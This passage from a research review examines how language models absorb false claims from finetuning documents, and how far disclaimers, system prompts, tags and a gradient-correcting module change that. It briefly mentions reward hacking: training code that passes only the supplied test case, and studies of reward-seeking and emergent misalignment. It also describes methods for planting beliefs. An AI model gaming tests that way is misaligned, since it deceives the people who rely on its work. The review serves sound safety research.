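When the researchers showed a model one of these documents and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily found the disclaimer and recognized that the document was false. This is the clearest evidence so far that what a model can work out from a text in its prompt may differ from what it retains after training on that text. Slocum and colleagues suggest that during training, the model may not use its ability to recognize false documents, or it may recognize them and absorb the claims anyway. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations.

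Before planting the false claims, they also trained the model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post that explained the technique, synthetic document finetuning. This had no effect on the model's belief in the claims. But a model can know that people sometimes train models on false documents without knowing that a particular document is false.

The argument from the loss predicts the split between egregious and plausible claims, but other explanations fit it too. Egregious claims were easier to dislodge in almost every test, with or without a disclaimer, so perhaps any weakening of the training shows up there first. There could also be a ceiling effect. With 40,000 documents, the usual number in these experiments, training continues far past the point where models come to believe the more plausible claims. A disclaimer that made each document half as persuasive might therefore not change the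 final result. Detecting its effect would require comparing the models early in training or using far fewer documents.

### Telling the model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues replaced the documents with invented conversations in which an assistant states the false claim to a user. Such conversations can plant a claim as effectively as documents can. A disclaimer in the user's message or the assistant's reply again reduced belief only for egregious claims.

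Then they added a *system prompt*, a block of instructions given to a chat model before the conversation starts. In it, they gave the whole false story, said it was false, and told the model that it must "pretend as if these facts are true". After training, they removed the system prompt and asked the usual questions. The model no longer believed any of the claims. One might have expected the claims to carry over more easily from these training conversations than from news articles or textbook pages, because the test questions looked much more like the conversations.

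The same instruction was less effective at the top of an ordinary document. It completely prevented belief in the egregious claims but did not fully prevent belief in the plausible ones. It also substantially lowered belief on one of the harder tests, in which the model reads full accounts of the true and false worlds and chooses between them.

Slocum and colleagues think that the instruction directs the weight changes to a part of the model that handles role-play, leaving its ordinary truthful behaviour unchanged. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't look inside the model for such a part. A simpler description is that chat models have had a lot of training in behaving differently under different system prompts, so they easily learn to produce a claim when the system prompt calls for it. They have had much less training in changing their behaviour based on the first line of a web page.

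Two 2025 papers on unwanted behaviour, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest the same. One reports that adding a single system prompt to the training data reduces unwanted side effects of finetuning. The other changes the training prompts into requests for the bad behaviour. For example, if the training data contain code that passes only the supplied test case, the prompt becomes a request for code that works on that case alone. This paper recommends using whichever prompt most strongly draws out the behaviour before any training.

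That advice fits the argument from the loss. If the prompt already makes the model likely to produce the text, training can reduce the loss only a little further by changing what the model does without the prompt. "Pretend that these facts are true" is a request for the false claims, while "this document is false" only describes them. The explanation is weakened by Slocum's experiments, where the long disclaimer also summarized the false story. The summary must have made the rest of the document much easier to predict, yet the disclaimer did not stop the model from adopting plausible claims.

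### Learning to depend on a label

The "pretend" result shows that a model can learn to repeat a claim only in a certain context. Even the short marker in Slocum's recipe has some effect of this kind. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) omits the marker because it ties the planted knowledge to a trigger and "partially suppresses the facts when that trigger is absent". Slocum and colleagues found that the marker mainly stops the model from mentioning the claim out of place and has little effect on how deeply the model believes it. Neither account suggests that a fixed label is enough to stop a model from learning a claim.

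Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, got a much stronger dependence on the label by varying it. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about false facts, where each document followed a tag that stated its fact. They then gave the model a tag with a false fact it had never trained on, and counted how often it acted on that fact without mentioning where the fact came from. On simple questions, the original model did so 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

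Sutradhar and Roger's tag differs from a disclaimer in two ways that should matter. It contains the fact, so it helps the model predict the document that follows. The training data also included ordinary questions with an empty tag, an irrelevant one or none, which the model had to answer as it would have before. These examples resemble the missing second row in the table about Odile. The experiment shows that finetuning can make a label control what a model treats as true. But Sutradhar and Roger wanted a model that treats its label as true, and their main results concern facts the model hadn't trained on. They don't show that a "false" label would stop a model from learning the facts in its training documents.

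### Changing the gradient instead of the text

In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) puts no warnings on the documents and instead uses a separate module to change what the model learns from them. Penman calls the failure of disclaimers "Negation Neglect", a term from Mayne and colleagues.

The *gradient* is the list of small changes to the weights that would reduce the loss fastest. In ordinary finetuning, an optimizer uses the gradient $g$ to update the adapter's weights $\phi$. Penman's module computes a correction $\hat r$ and adds it before each update:

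$$\phi_{\text{new}} = \text{Adam}(\phi_{\text{old}},\; g + \hat r),$$

where Adam is a standard optimizer. At each adapter in the model, a small network works out the correction as follows:

1. For every token in the document, it reads the vector going into the adapter, the gradient coming back to it, and what the adapter currently adds to the model.
2. It proposes a change to the gradient for that token.
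3. It averages the proposals over the document and adds the result to the ordinary gradient.

The module has to learn which corrections to make, and it does so before it sees any of the documents used in the final test. For this, Penman generated about 40,000 documents on some 4,000 invented subjects and added four larger existing sets of documents. A "teacher" copy of the model reads a passage together with a note that its contents are fictional, then answers questions about it. A "student" copy trains on the same documents through the module, without the note, and answers the same questions with no document in view. The module's own parameters $\psi$ then change to bring the student's answers closer to the teacher's, using the loss

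$$\mathcal L(\psi) = \sum_s \bigl[\text{KL}_{\text{claim}}(\phi_s) + \text{KL}_{\text{other}}(\phi_s)\bigr].$$

Each KL term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at a point $s$ in the student's training. The first term covers questions about the invented subjects, and the second covers unrelated questions, on which the student should behave exactly as it did before. This preparation took about 190 hours on H100 processors, after which the module stays fixed and can be used on new documents.

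One of the teacher's answers describes the polymer Crysolene-7 as fictional, along with the scientist and institute behind it, but still gives the polymer's reported strength. The aim is for the student to recall the documents' claims and label them as fiction.

### What the module achieved

Penman tested Qwen3 8B in four scenarios. Two were long runs of 656 training steps. In one, the documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and in the other they described an invented dentist in Portland. The other two were short runs of 20 steps, one on 24 invented novelists and one on a mixture of 50 other invented subjects. The table shows the percentage of answers that coherently treated the claims as false.

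| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain documents | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents with disclaimers before and after | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Plain documents, plus a teacher during training | 95 | 100 | not run | not run |
| Module, "this is fictional" | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |
| Module, "Redwood Research planted this" | 99 | 90 | 93 | 98 |

Penman summarizes these results as about 9% for disclaimers and 91% for the module. The 9% is the average of the second row, and the 91% is close to the average over both versions of the module. The plain "fictional" version alone averages 88%.

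The difference between the first two rows shows the effect of the disclaimers. They made no difference for Sheeran or the novelists and helped slightly with the mixture. The model did worse with them on the dentist, but the 30% figure for plain documents is uncertain by 20 percentage points either way. Penman also recorded answers every five steps during the long runs. The models gradually moved towards believing the claims, and the disclaimers did little to slow this. This makes it less likely that disclaimers have a large early effect that later documents hide, although Penman's runs used a different model and different claims from Slocum's.

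The scores for the invented novelists call for more caution. Some questions ask for a detail as if the subject existed. Jung and Gonen found that models often make up details about invented things without any training on them, and Penman's table has no score for the original Qwen model on these questions. Some of the answers counted as failures might therefore have occurred without the training. Qwen itself also judged the answers in the two short scenarios, whereas GPT-5.5 judged the Sheeran and dentist ones using separate criteria for each question.

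The method in the third row is simpler. The model trains on the plain documents while a second loss pulls its answers towards those of a teacher that treats the claims as fictional. This method matched or beat the "fictional" module in both scenarios where Penman tried it, but it needs new questions and new teacher answers for every subject.

Together, the last three rows show that a small adapter has the capacity to store both the content of these documents and the fact that it is fictional. Disclaimers fail because ordinary finetuning doesn't tend to arrive at weights that store both. The model trained through the module also kept its general ability, scoring 70% and 46% on two standard tests, against 70% and 43% for the original.

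In the last row, the teacher attributed the documents to a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Models trained this way named that source in 79% of the answers that rejected the claims about the dentist and 10% of those that rejected the claims about Sheeran, where more of the questions were neutral. They never named it when the question was unrelated to the planted claim. This is close to how a careful reader would handle a second-hand story, remembering the source and mentioning it when the truth of the story is in question.

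One researcher tested the method on one fairly small model, trained only through low-rank adapters. Each combination of model, adapter and label needs its own module, and the error ranges come from re-running the tests with the same module instead of training several. The module stops working if the later finetuning uses a lower learning rate than the one it was prepared for. It also makes the largest component of the weights about 12 times as strong as in ordinary training, though capping this did little harm to the results. Penman says the label survives further training that pushes towards the claim, but the module stayed on for the false documents throughout the long runs, so those runs don't show what would happen after it was removed.

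Someone also has to know which documents are false before training begins. That is easy for researchers who wrote the documents, but much harder for a company training a model on billions of web pages.

### Why the warning doesn't carry over

Slocum and colleagues made the disclaimer longer, more specific and more absurd, but none of these changes stopped the model from learning plausible claims. A lack of prominence alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why the disclaimer fails.

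Penman wonders whether a disclaimer has too few tokens compared with the document. The shortest one in Slocum's experiments has 16 words, or around 3% of a 500-token document. Neither paper varies this share alone, so the idea remains untested. Slocum's longer disclaimers are evidence against a simple version of it. There is also a theoretical reason to doubt it, since even a short disclaimer at the top is part of the context for every later token and can influence all of those predictions. Length matters more if a disclaimer works through the loss on its own tokens, which are the only part of the document about whether the claims are true.

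A third explanation concerns what models learned before finetuning. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources in their prompts, points out that most training text has no record of its source. Models therefore have to judge reliability mainly by style, and get little practice with explicit labels. This would explain why system prompts work and first lines of documents don't, and why Sutradhar and Roger's model improved as the number of tagged facts grew. It is still a suggestion, since the benchmark doesn't compare models trained with and without labels.

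The argument from the loss is also untested, but testing it would take little compute. Before any finetuning, one could measure how much each disclaimer lowers the model's loss on the false sentences below it. If the argument is right, the disclaimers that lower the loss most should protect the model best, and controlling for this reduction should remove most of the difference between egregious and plausible claims.

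None of these explanations settles what the model takes from a disclaimed document. It may simply associate the words in it, as the mention prediction has it. Or it may read each sentence correctly as an assertion and lose only the connection to the disclaimer, which would be commitment calculated one sentence at a time. Documents that state a false claim affirmatively can't separate these two possibilities. Adding a negated sentence under the same disclaimer would:

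| Training text | Careful reader | Association of words | One sentence at a time | Text type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every statement below is false. Odile Brask keeps bees. | no | yes | yes | as before |
| Every statement below is false. Odile Brask does not keep bees. | yes | yes | no | as before |

Slocum's results for plausible claims match both of the middle columns in the first row. The tests of belief depth suggest that the model learns more than an association, because linking "cake" with "450" seems unlikely to change an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. But those tests used documents without disclaimers. For documents with disclaimers, the researchers asked only direct questions about the claim, so the remaining belief could be shallower than it looks.

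## Tags that change what a model learns

Plain-English warnings do little to stop a model from learning plausible false claims. But a meaningless string of letters can change how much a model learns from the text after it, if earlier training made that string informative. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues first reported this in 2023 and published it in 2024 as *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They call it *implicit meta-learning* because one round of ordinary training changes how the model learns in the next, without being designed to.

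### Two rounds of finetuning

The experiment gives each of 4,000 famous people a random string as an alias. The training data contain short definitions and question-and-answer pairs, always as separate examples. A definition consists of one of two tags, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", which means that xyz is Cleopatra. Both tags are random six-character strings. A question-and-answer pair uses only the alias, as in "What did xyz do?" with the answer "Queen".

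| Round | Tag | Definition | Question-and-answer pairs in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | answers fit Cleopatra |
| 1 | unreliable | abc is Socrates | answers don't fit Socrates (abc lived in the UK) |
| 2 | reliable | bgn is Darwin | none |
| 2 | unreliable | qwe is Curie | none |

In the first round, a model could predict the answers better by using only the definitions with the reliable tag. The second round had no answers to predict, and the training loss on the definitions was practically the same for both tags. The researchers then tested the model with questions about the new aliases, such as what qwe did. A model that had learned the definition would output "scientist".

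Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model, answered more of these questions correctly when the definition had carried the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant". They repeated the experiment 20 times with new tags and aliases, so the result can't depend on one string happening to look trustworthy. The tags made a larger difference when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although the model got fewer of those questions right overall.

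The unreliable tag weakened learning but didn't prevent it. In the first round, the model did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on aliases with no definition, so it must have absorbed some of the false definitions. The researchers suggest this happened through "association by proximity", which matches the mention prediction.

### What the effect depends on

Krasheninnikov and colleagues varied how reliably the tags predicted which definitions fitted the answers. A tag that was right only half the time made no difference. When the tags were right 95% of the time, they mattered more than the answers, and the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag.

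The researchers also included a third tag in the second round that the model had never seen. When they asked for names, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this result; one would expect a new tag to fall between the other two. The model did do better with the reliable tag than with the new one when they trained it on both rounds' data together. So the two-round experiment is good evidence that the model learned to treat the two familiar tags differently, but weaker evidence that it learned to trust the reliable one.

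The tag's position also matters. When the tag came after the alias and the name, it had no effect on questions about names and a weaker effect on other questions. This fits the earlier argument that a disclaimer at the end of a document can't influence the model's predictions of the text before it.

The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. Larger models have also learned more about famous people, though, and a model that hasn't learned where Socrates lived can't detect that a definition conflicts with an answer. The effect also appeared in models that had not learned language. A very small model trained from scratch on lists of numbers showed a weak version, and an image classifier showed a much clearer one when the training data included enough aliases.

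Larger batches (more examples per weight update) weakened the effect, and it practically disappeared when every update used the whole dataset. But accuracy fell on all the questions, so the effect may have weakened only because the model learned less of everything.

### How a tag could act on an update

Suppose $g_D$ is the gradient of the loss on a definition and $g_Q$ the gradient of the loss on a question about the same alias. In plain gradient descent, one step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_D$, which changes the loss on the question by approximately

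$$\Delta L_Q \approx -\eta\; g_D \cdot g_Q.$$

Training on the definition therefore helps with the question to the extent that the two gradients point the same way. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment after the first round, before the model had seen any of the second round's definitions, and found it was greater for definitions with the reliable tag. The first round had changed the weights so that the model would learn more from the same kind of sentence when it carried that tag. It is still unclear why ordinary training has this effect.

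The model might instead store all the definitions and later retrieve only those from the reliable source. To check this, the researchers trained a probe to predict which tag an alias had come with from the model's internal vectors as it answered questions. The probe failed with the usual word order but succeeded when the alias came before the tag. So in the main experiment, the model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers.

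Perhaps the tags come to mean "is" and "is not". In a footnote, the researchers describe skipping the first round and using those words as the tags. The model answered better from the "is" definitions than from the "is not" definitions when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country. This is one of the few cases where a model was trained on ordinary negation and tested without the text in view, and the result only partly supports the commitment prediction. It isn't a fair comparison with the random tags, because a model that skips the first round has had no practice answering questions about aliases.

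### Sources, web addresses and abduction

Most later work has taken other approaches. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can use facts from its training to explain what it observes. They finetuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots, but not on any examples of their replies. One of the chatbots, Pangolin, always answers in German. After a conversation containing German replies, GPT-4o gave its name as Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it saw no replies. It failed to identify the other two chatbots by name, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

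In a second experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o in rounds on answers with more and more words that begin with vowels, the habit of a chatbot called Axolotl. A model already trained on descriptions of the chatbot reached 50% vowel-initial words after four rounds, while a model without that training took seven. Earlier training can therefore change how fast a model learns something else.

Imran and colleagues suggest that implicit meta-learning is also abduction, in which the model infers that a source is reliable because that best explains why the answers agree with it. This is a reasonable description of the first round, but it doesn't explain why the inference should affect later weight updates. They also didn't test the idea with sources.

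Developers can also label documents during a model's original training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes putting each document's web domain above it for the first 90% of training and leaving it out for the rest. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without them on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores reduced the number of tokens needed by the same amount as web addresses. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels can also hurt performance, because models trained with them are worse at inferring what kind of text a short passage comes from. These experiments measure general performance and don't show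 whether a model believes some sites more than others.

Slocum and colleagues looked for implicit meta-learning by varying the people and institutions cited in their documents, but this made no difference. Their finetuning didn't reward the model for noticing who was cited, so any effect would have had to come from its original training. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief somewhat, though it also made the documents more generic.

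A model can learn to favour a source when training rewards it for doing so. In *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026), three models learned to choose the better of two products, each labelled with an unfamiliar source. When later offered two equally good products, they favoured or avoided a source according to how often its products had been the better ones in training. However, this preference affects how a model chooses between items in the prompt, not what it learns from a source's text.

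### Believing whatever is in the tag

Sutradhar and Roger, whose model learned to act on whatever fact was in its tag, also tested whether it would keep asserting such facts when challenged. In the test, a user asks whether a claim is accurate, objects once, and then says that authoritative references state the opposite. The model passes only if it asserts the claim in its first answer and again after both objections.

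The original Qwen3 8B, given the same tag, treated the false fact as true in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. The figure rose to 55% after a further stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag.

A model could do this while still registering that the claim is false. Sutradhar and Roger therefore looked for signs of falsity in its internal vectors, using a tool called a *Jacobian lens*. For each middle layer, the lens has a matrix that estimates how that layer's vector will affect the final layer. The measure works as follows:

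1. Multiply the layer's vector by the matrix, then use the model's own output step to turn the result into scores for words.
2. Take the ten highest-scoring tokens and count those on a list of English and Chinese falsity words, such as "wrong" and "mistaken".
3. Average the counts over layers 16 to 28 and over many facts.

At the end of the tag, the original model scored 0.534 for false facts and 0.007 for true ones. The model trained on tagged documents scored 0.013 and 0.010, so the measure no longer distinguished false facts from true ones. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave similar results, which makes it unlikely that the old lens had merely stopped working on the trained models' vectors.

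Training also lowered the score outside the tag. For another set of false statements, placed in the system prompt without a tag, the score was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31 to 0.34 in the trained ones. Training had made signs of falsity rarer in general and removed them almost completely inside the tag. The score also poorly predicted which individual facts the model would maintain under pressure. The correlation was 0.03 before reinforcement learning and −0.37, in the expected direction, afterwards.

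Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that reinforcement learning may have taught the model only not to mention the tag. A larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, acted on about 90% of tagged facts after training, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, which looks more like following an instruction than believing a fact. Since the tag is in the prompt during the test, these results don't show that the model has absorbed the new fact.

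The tag's effect also depended on the learning rate. At the rate the researchers chose, the model treated a fact as true only inside the tag. At twice that rate, it also began to treat the fact as true without the tag.

### Two framings of one falsehood

The instructions used to generate false training text can affect what a model learns, even when they are left out of the training data. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used two system prompts to have a model write answers based on false outcomes, such as Britain voting to stay in the European Union. One prompt told the model to answer incorrectly and never admit that the claim was false, while the other described a world in which the claim was true. The researchers removed both prompts before finetuning, so the model trained only on the questions and answers.

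Both versions taught the model to state the false outcome, but the first made it more *misaligned*, meaning more likely to give harmful or otherwise concerning answers to unrelated questions, for 11 of the 12 facts. Misalignment was greater where a probe showed that the model still represented the true outcome as true. The correlation was 0.96 for the first version and 0.80 for the second, excluding one exception, a fact about Pluto. These results show that two sets of answers can teach the same false statement but leave the model in different internal states. With so few facts, they don't prove that the conflict between what the model states and what it represents as true causes the misalignment.

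### What gives a label its force

Tags seem to affect what a model learns because using them helped the model during training. Krasheninnikov's model could answer more questions in the first round by treating the two tags differently. Sutradhar and Roger's tags helped their model predict the documents. Putting the same disclaimer above every document about Odile Brask offers almost no such benefit. For the disclaimer to work, the model would have to apply the meaning of "false" while its weights are changing, and the loss doesn't require that.

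This is an interpretation, since none of these studies compares the two kinds of label directly. A label's meaning clearly has some effect, because "is not" had some effect without a first round and disclaimers weaken belief in egregious claims. The texts also differ, and a tag in front of a three-part definition may be easier to use than a sentence above 500 tokens of prose.

An experiment could separate payoff from meaning by giving them opposite effects. In the first round, the model would train on labelled profiles of many invented people, along with separate questions whose answers either agree with the profiles or contradict them. In the second round, it would train on profiles of new people, including Odile, with the same label but no questions. The table shows how much the model should learn from the new profiles, compared with unlabelled ones.

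| Label | Answers in the first round | If only payoff matters | If only meaning matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every statement below is false." | contradict the profiles | less | less |
| "Every statement below is false." | agree with the profiles | no less | less |
| "Every statement below is false." | no questions | no less | less |
| Random string | contradict the profiles | less | no less |
| Random string | agree with the profiles | no less | no less |

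The second row is the most informative because the label's meaning conflicts with what training rewards. If both meaning and reward affect learning, the model should learn least in the first row.

Rewording the warning would test what the model learned in the first round. After training with "Every statement below is false", the researchers could label the new profiles "None of what follows is true". If the model has only learned to discount text after a particular string of words, the new warning should have no effect. If it has learned to apply what a warning means, the protection should extend to the new wording, and a modest number of contradicted documents might be enough to make ordinary disclaimers work.

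## The bushfire posts: a number fades and a description stays

Researchers wrote nearly all the training texts described so far and made up most of the claims in them. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) instead uses posts that people shared on Facebook during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts contain no disclaimers or negations, but they are useful because their claim has two parts, a count and a description of the people counted. Models trained on the posts kept the description much better than the count.

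In a release on 6 January 2020, New South Wales police reported that they had taken legal action against 183 people for bushfire-related offences since 8 November (reprinted in The Beagle as *Police take legal action against more than 180 people so far*, 2020). The action ranged from cautions to criminal charges. Police had charged 24 people over alleged deliberately lit fires. They had taken action against another 53 for allegedly ignoring a total fire ban, and 47 for allegedly dropping a lit cigarette or match.

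One of the Facebook posts turned this into "183 arsonists were arrested", and another said that police "made over 180 arrests for arson". The police reported the number 183 and accused some people of lighting fires on purpose, but they didn't accuse 183 people of it. A correction can keep the description and lower the number to 24, or keep the number and say that 183 people faced legal action of some kind.

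### What the models said about the fires

Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of a small Qwen model on the misleading posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral background text. The model is named Qwen3.5 in the paper's main text and Qwen2.5-1.5B in its appendix. They ran each condition three times with different random seeds. Each run covered 256,000 tokens, and the 100 misleading passages made up 1.76% of them.

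All three conditions also included true passages about other fire offences, which gave 183 as the number of people facing legal action. A model could therefore learn the number without the posts.

The researchers then used 12 prompts to ask each model for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. None of the prompts contained the false claim, and ten didn't mention arson. Two annotators labelled the claims in each answer without knowing which model had written it.

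| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests (of 36) | Answers with a wrong count of people charged over deliberate fires (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 | 17 |
| Corrected posts | 3 | 18 |
| Neutral text | 1 | 2 |

The original model never asserted arson arrests. Of the 15 assertions after misleading training, 13 came in reply to prompts that didn't mention arson. The three runs with misleading training produced 5, 2 and 8 assertions, while no run in the other conditions produced more than one.

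Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, for example "13 people were arrested for arson" in one briefing. Searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

The last column of the table shows that models trained on the corrected posts gave wrong counts as often as models trained on the misleading ones. When asked for a short news brief, two of the three models trained on corrected posts wrote that police had charged 14 people over alleged deliberately lit fires. They reproduced the true description but not the true number, so the errors with numbers aren't specific to misinformation.

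Information in the prompt had a strong effect. When four more prompts explained the legal categories correctly, without giving any numbers, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on misleading posts asserted any arson arrests. This shows that the models could use a correction in the prompt, but not that their weights had changed.

### Changing the count and the wording separately

The posts changed both the count and the legal description, so Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied them one at a time. The passages gave the count as 24 or 183 and described either charges over fires allegedly lit deliberately or arrests for arson. They again did three training runs for each combination and asked each trained model four questions, which gives 12 answers per row.

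| Count in training | Wording in training | Asserted arson arrests (%) | Gave the number 183 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | charges | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | arrests for arson | 58.3 | 0 |
| 183 | charges | 0 | 41.7 |
| 183 | arrests for arson | 66.7 | 41.7 |
| none (neutral text) | none | 0 | 0 |

The difference between 58.3% and 66.7% is a single answer, so the count had no clear effect on whether a model said there had been arrests. The wording had a large effect in all three runs. Models trained on the charges wording described people as charged over deliberate fires in at least half of their answers, while models trained on the arrest wording never did.

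The wording had the same effect on answers to the 12 earlier prompts. Models trained on "arrests for arson" asserted such arrests in 14 of 36 answers when the count was 24 and in 16 of 36 when it was 183. Models trained on the charges wording asserted them in none. The number appeared less often, in 4 of 36 answers in each condition that had used it.

Tian and Rizoiu's conclusion that the wording is what teaches the misleading story depends on what counts as the story. A passage saying that police charged 183 people over deliberately lit fires is about as false as the original posts, yet it scores zero in the arrests column. "24 arrests for arson" is much closer to the police figures, yet it produced many arrest assertions. The experiment establishes that a model can learn the number or the description without the other, and that it tends to reuse the description it was trained on.

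### Wrong decisions without the number

In another test, the researchers asked the three models trained on the original posts how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires. Each model answered 16 versions of the question about a quarter of the way through training and again at the end. The models answered exactly 183 in 22 of 48 replies the first time and in 3 of 48 at the end.

They then checked whether each reply was above 50 and above 100, as if a decision depended on it. The true count, 24, is below both thresholds. Wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96 even though the false number had almost disappeared. The main reason is that, of the 22 early replies that gave 183, 15 had changed to 133, which is also above both thresholds.

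However, wrong decisions also rose after neutral training, from 55 to 68. This was a larger rise than after the misleading posts, and many of the neutral models' replies were also 133. The misleading posts can help explain why models trained on them made more wrong decisions than the neutral models at both points, but not why wrong decisions increased during training. Models trained on the corrected posts ended with 48 wrong decisions. No model answered 24 at the end.

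A number that disappears from a model's replies may still leave a trace in its weights. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, trained a Qwen3 model on 20 invented facts, one after another, and tracked the probability of a sentence stating each fact. When they trained by repeating fixed statements, there were 54 cases in which the model later failed every question about an earlier fact. In those cases, a median of 69% of the original rise in log probability remained. Tian and Rizoiu measured replies, so the number 183 could still be more probable than it was before training.

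### Gist, or a description nobody questions

Tian and Rizoiu compare their results to human memory. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store both the exact form of what they learn and its *gist*, or general meaning, and the gist lasts longer. *Linear Spatial–Numeric Associations Aid Memory for Single Numbers* (Opfer, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes how this applies to numbers. Someone who hears that a farmer has 11 cows and 3 dogs may soon forget the numbers but remember that there were more cows than dogs. In the same way, a model might forget 183 and remember that police arrested many people for arson.

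This fits the description better than it fits the size of the number. We might expect a model that retained "a lot of arrests" to answer "nearly 200", but some answers were 13 or 18. The wrong numbers look more like 183 with a digit changed or dropped, and the corrected models' 14 differs from 24 by one digit. Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, also argues that the theory explains vague memories of real events well but is less useful for errors that come from misinformation, where people have acquired a new, false memory. The arson story is an error of the second kind.

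The other reading is this reference's own and is based on the difference between a sentence's main point and its background assumptions. "Police made 183 arrests for arson" naturally answers the question "How many?" Someone who replies "No, it was 24" corrects the number but accepts, perhaps without noticing, that arson arrests are the right thing to count. Negation can have the same effect, since many readers of "Police didn't make 183 arrests for arson" will think that police made some arson arrests, but fewer than 183.

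People overlook wrong descriptions in questions about numbers. Most people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the biblical story is about Noah. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, gave 98 students 20 questions with a wrong name or term in them. The students answered nearly half as if nothing were wrong, even though "can't say" was always an option. *Hungarian Structural Focus* describes an experiment in which people noticed the error more often when the sentence emphasized the wrong name, as in "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark."

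Some public corrections of the arson claim disputed the number and others disputed the description, so people can challenge a description even when it isn't the obvious target. AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021) explained the different offences, but its verdict compared the 24 people police had charged with the 183 in the post. Complaints about a newspaper headline, "arson arrest toll hits 183", objected to the description. Australia's Press Council found no breach of its standards, but noted that the newspaper had changed "arsonists" to "arson cases" in its online article and clarified the period covered.

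The linguistic reading is the weaker of the two explanations for what happened in the models. The posts asserted their claim without negating it, and the misleading condition wasn't designed to include a rebuttal that could have removed the number and left the description in place. The corrected models also lost a true number that nobody had challenged. A simpler explanation than either is that a small model retains a familiar phrase more easily than an arbitrary string of digits. The linguistic reading is more relevant to models trained on denials and fact-checks, because those texts may negate only the number.

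Swapping the roles of the number and the description would help separate the explanations. In "The 183 people were arsonists", the number is in the background and the description is the main point. If numbers are just hard to retain, 183 should fade as quickly as before. If background content lasts longer, 183 should fade more slowly, and corrections written in reply should be more likely to target "arsonists". The test should also use other claims, since the bushfire results come from one family of claims with three seeds per condition.

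### What true statements repaired

*The continued influence effect and situation models* describes how people often still agree with an explanation after a news report retracts it. The bushfire study doesn't show whether a model would do the same, because its "corrected" models trained on corrected posts from the start. In a separate study of capital cities, Tian and Rizoiu did train models on falsehoods first and then on the truth.

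They first trained models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then tested them both with direct questions and with a game:

1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one.
2. The model, which can't see the board, answers seven yes/no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities.
3. A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the answers. It can tolerate one wrong answer.

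After 1,000 false statements per country, eight models favoured the false capital on 95.8 to 100% of direct tests, but their answers led to it in only 2.7 to 21.3% of games. A model can therefore favour a planted falsehood in almost every direct test but seldom use it in a different kind of task.

In the correction study, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained first on text in which false capitals had replaced the true ones, and then on true statements. Across three runs, it went back to preferring the true capital in 96.4 to 100% of direct comparisons. But its accuracy in the game fell from between 81.1 and 93.5% before the correction to 10.8%, compared with 12.5% for picking a city at random. Models not trained on the false statements scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

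The corrected models chose the false capitals on only 25 of 825 boards, so they hadn't retained them. But their yes/no answers had become almost uninformative. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and 49.0% where it wasn't. Something about training on falsehoods and then on the truth had damaged their ability to answer this kind of question, and the study doesn't identify the cause.

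The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones instead of replacing them. In that case, correction restored the direct answers, and average game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. Llama and Gemma models also got worse at decision tasks after correction, but so did copies that had never trained on falsehoods, so the decline can't be attributed to the false statements.

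In the version with true and false statements side by side, further training on text that didn't mention the countries didn't reduce the false answers either. The number of answers beginning with the false capital rose from 121 to 146 of 165. A city's name is as exact as the bushfire number, 183, so exactness alone probably doesn't explain why that number faded, though the two studies differ too much to compare directly.
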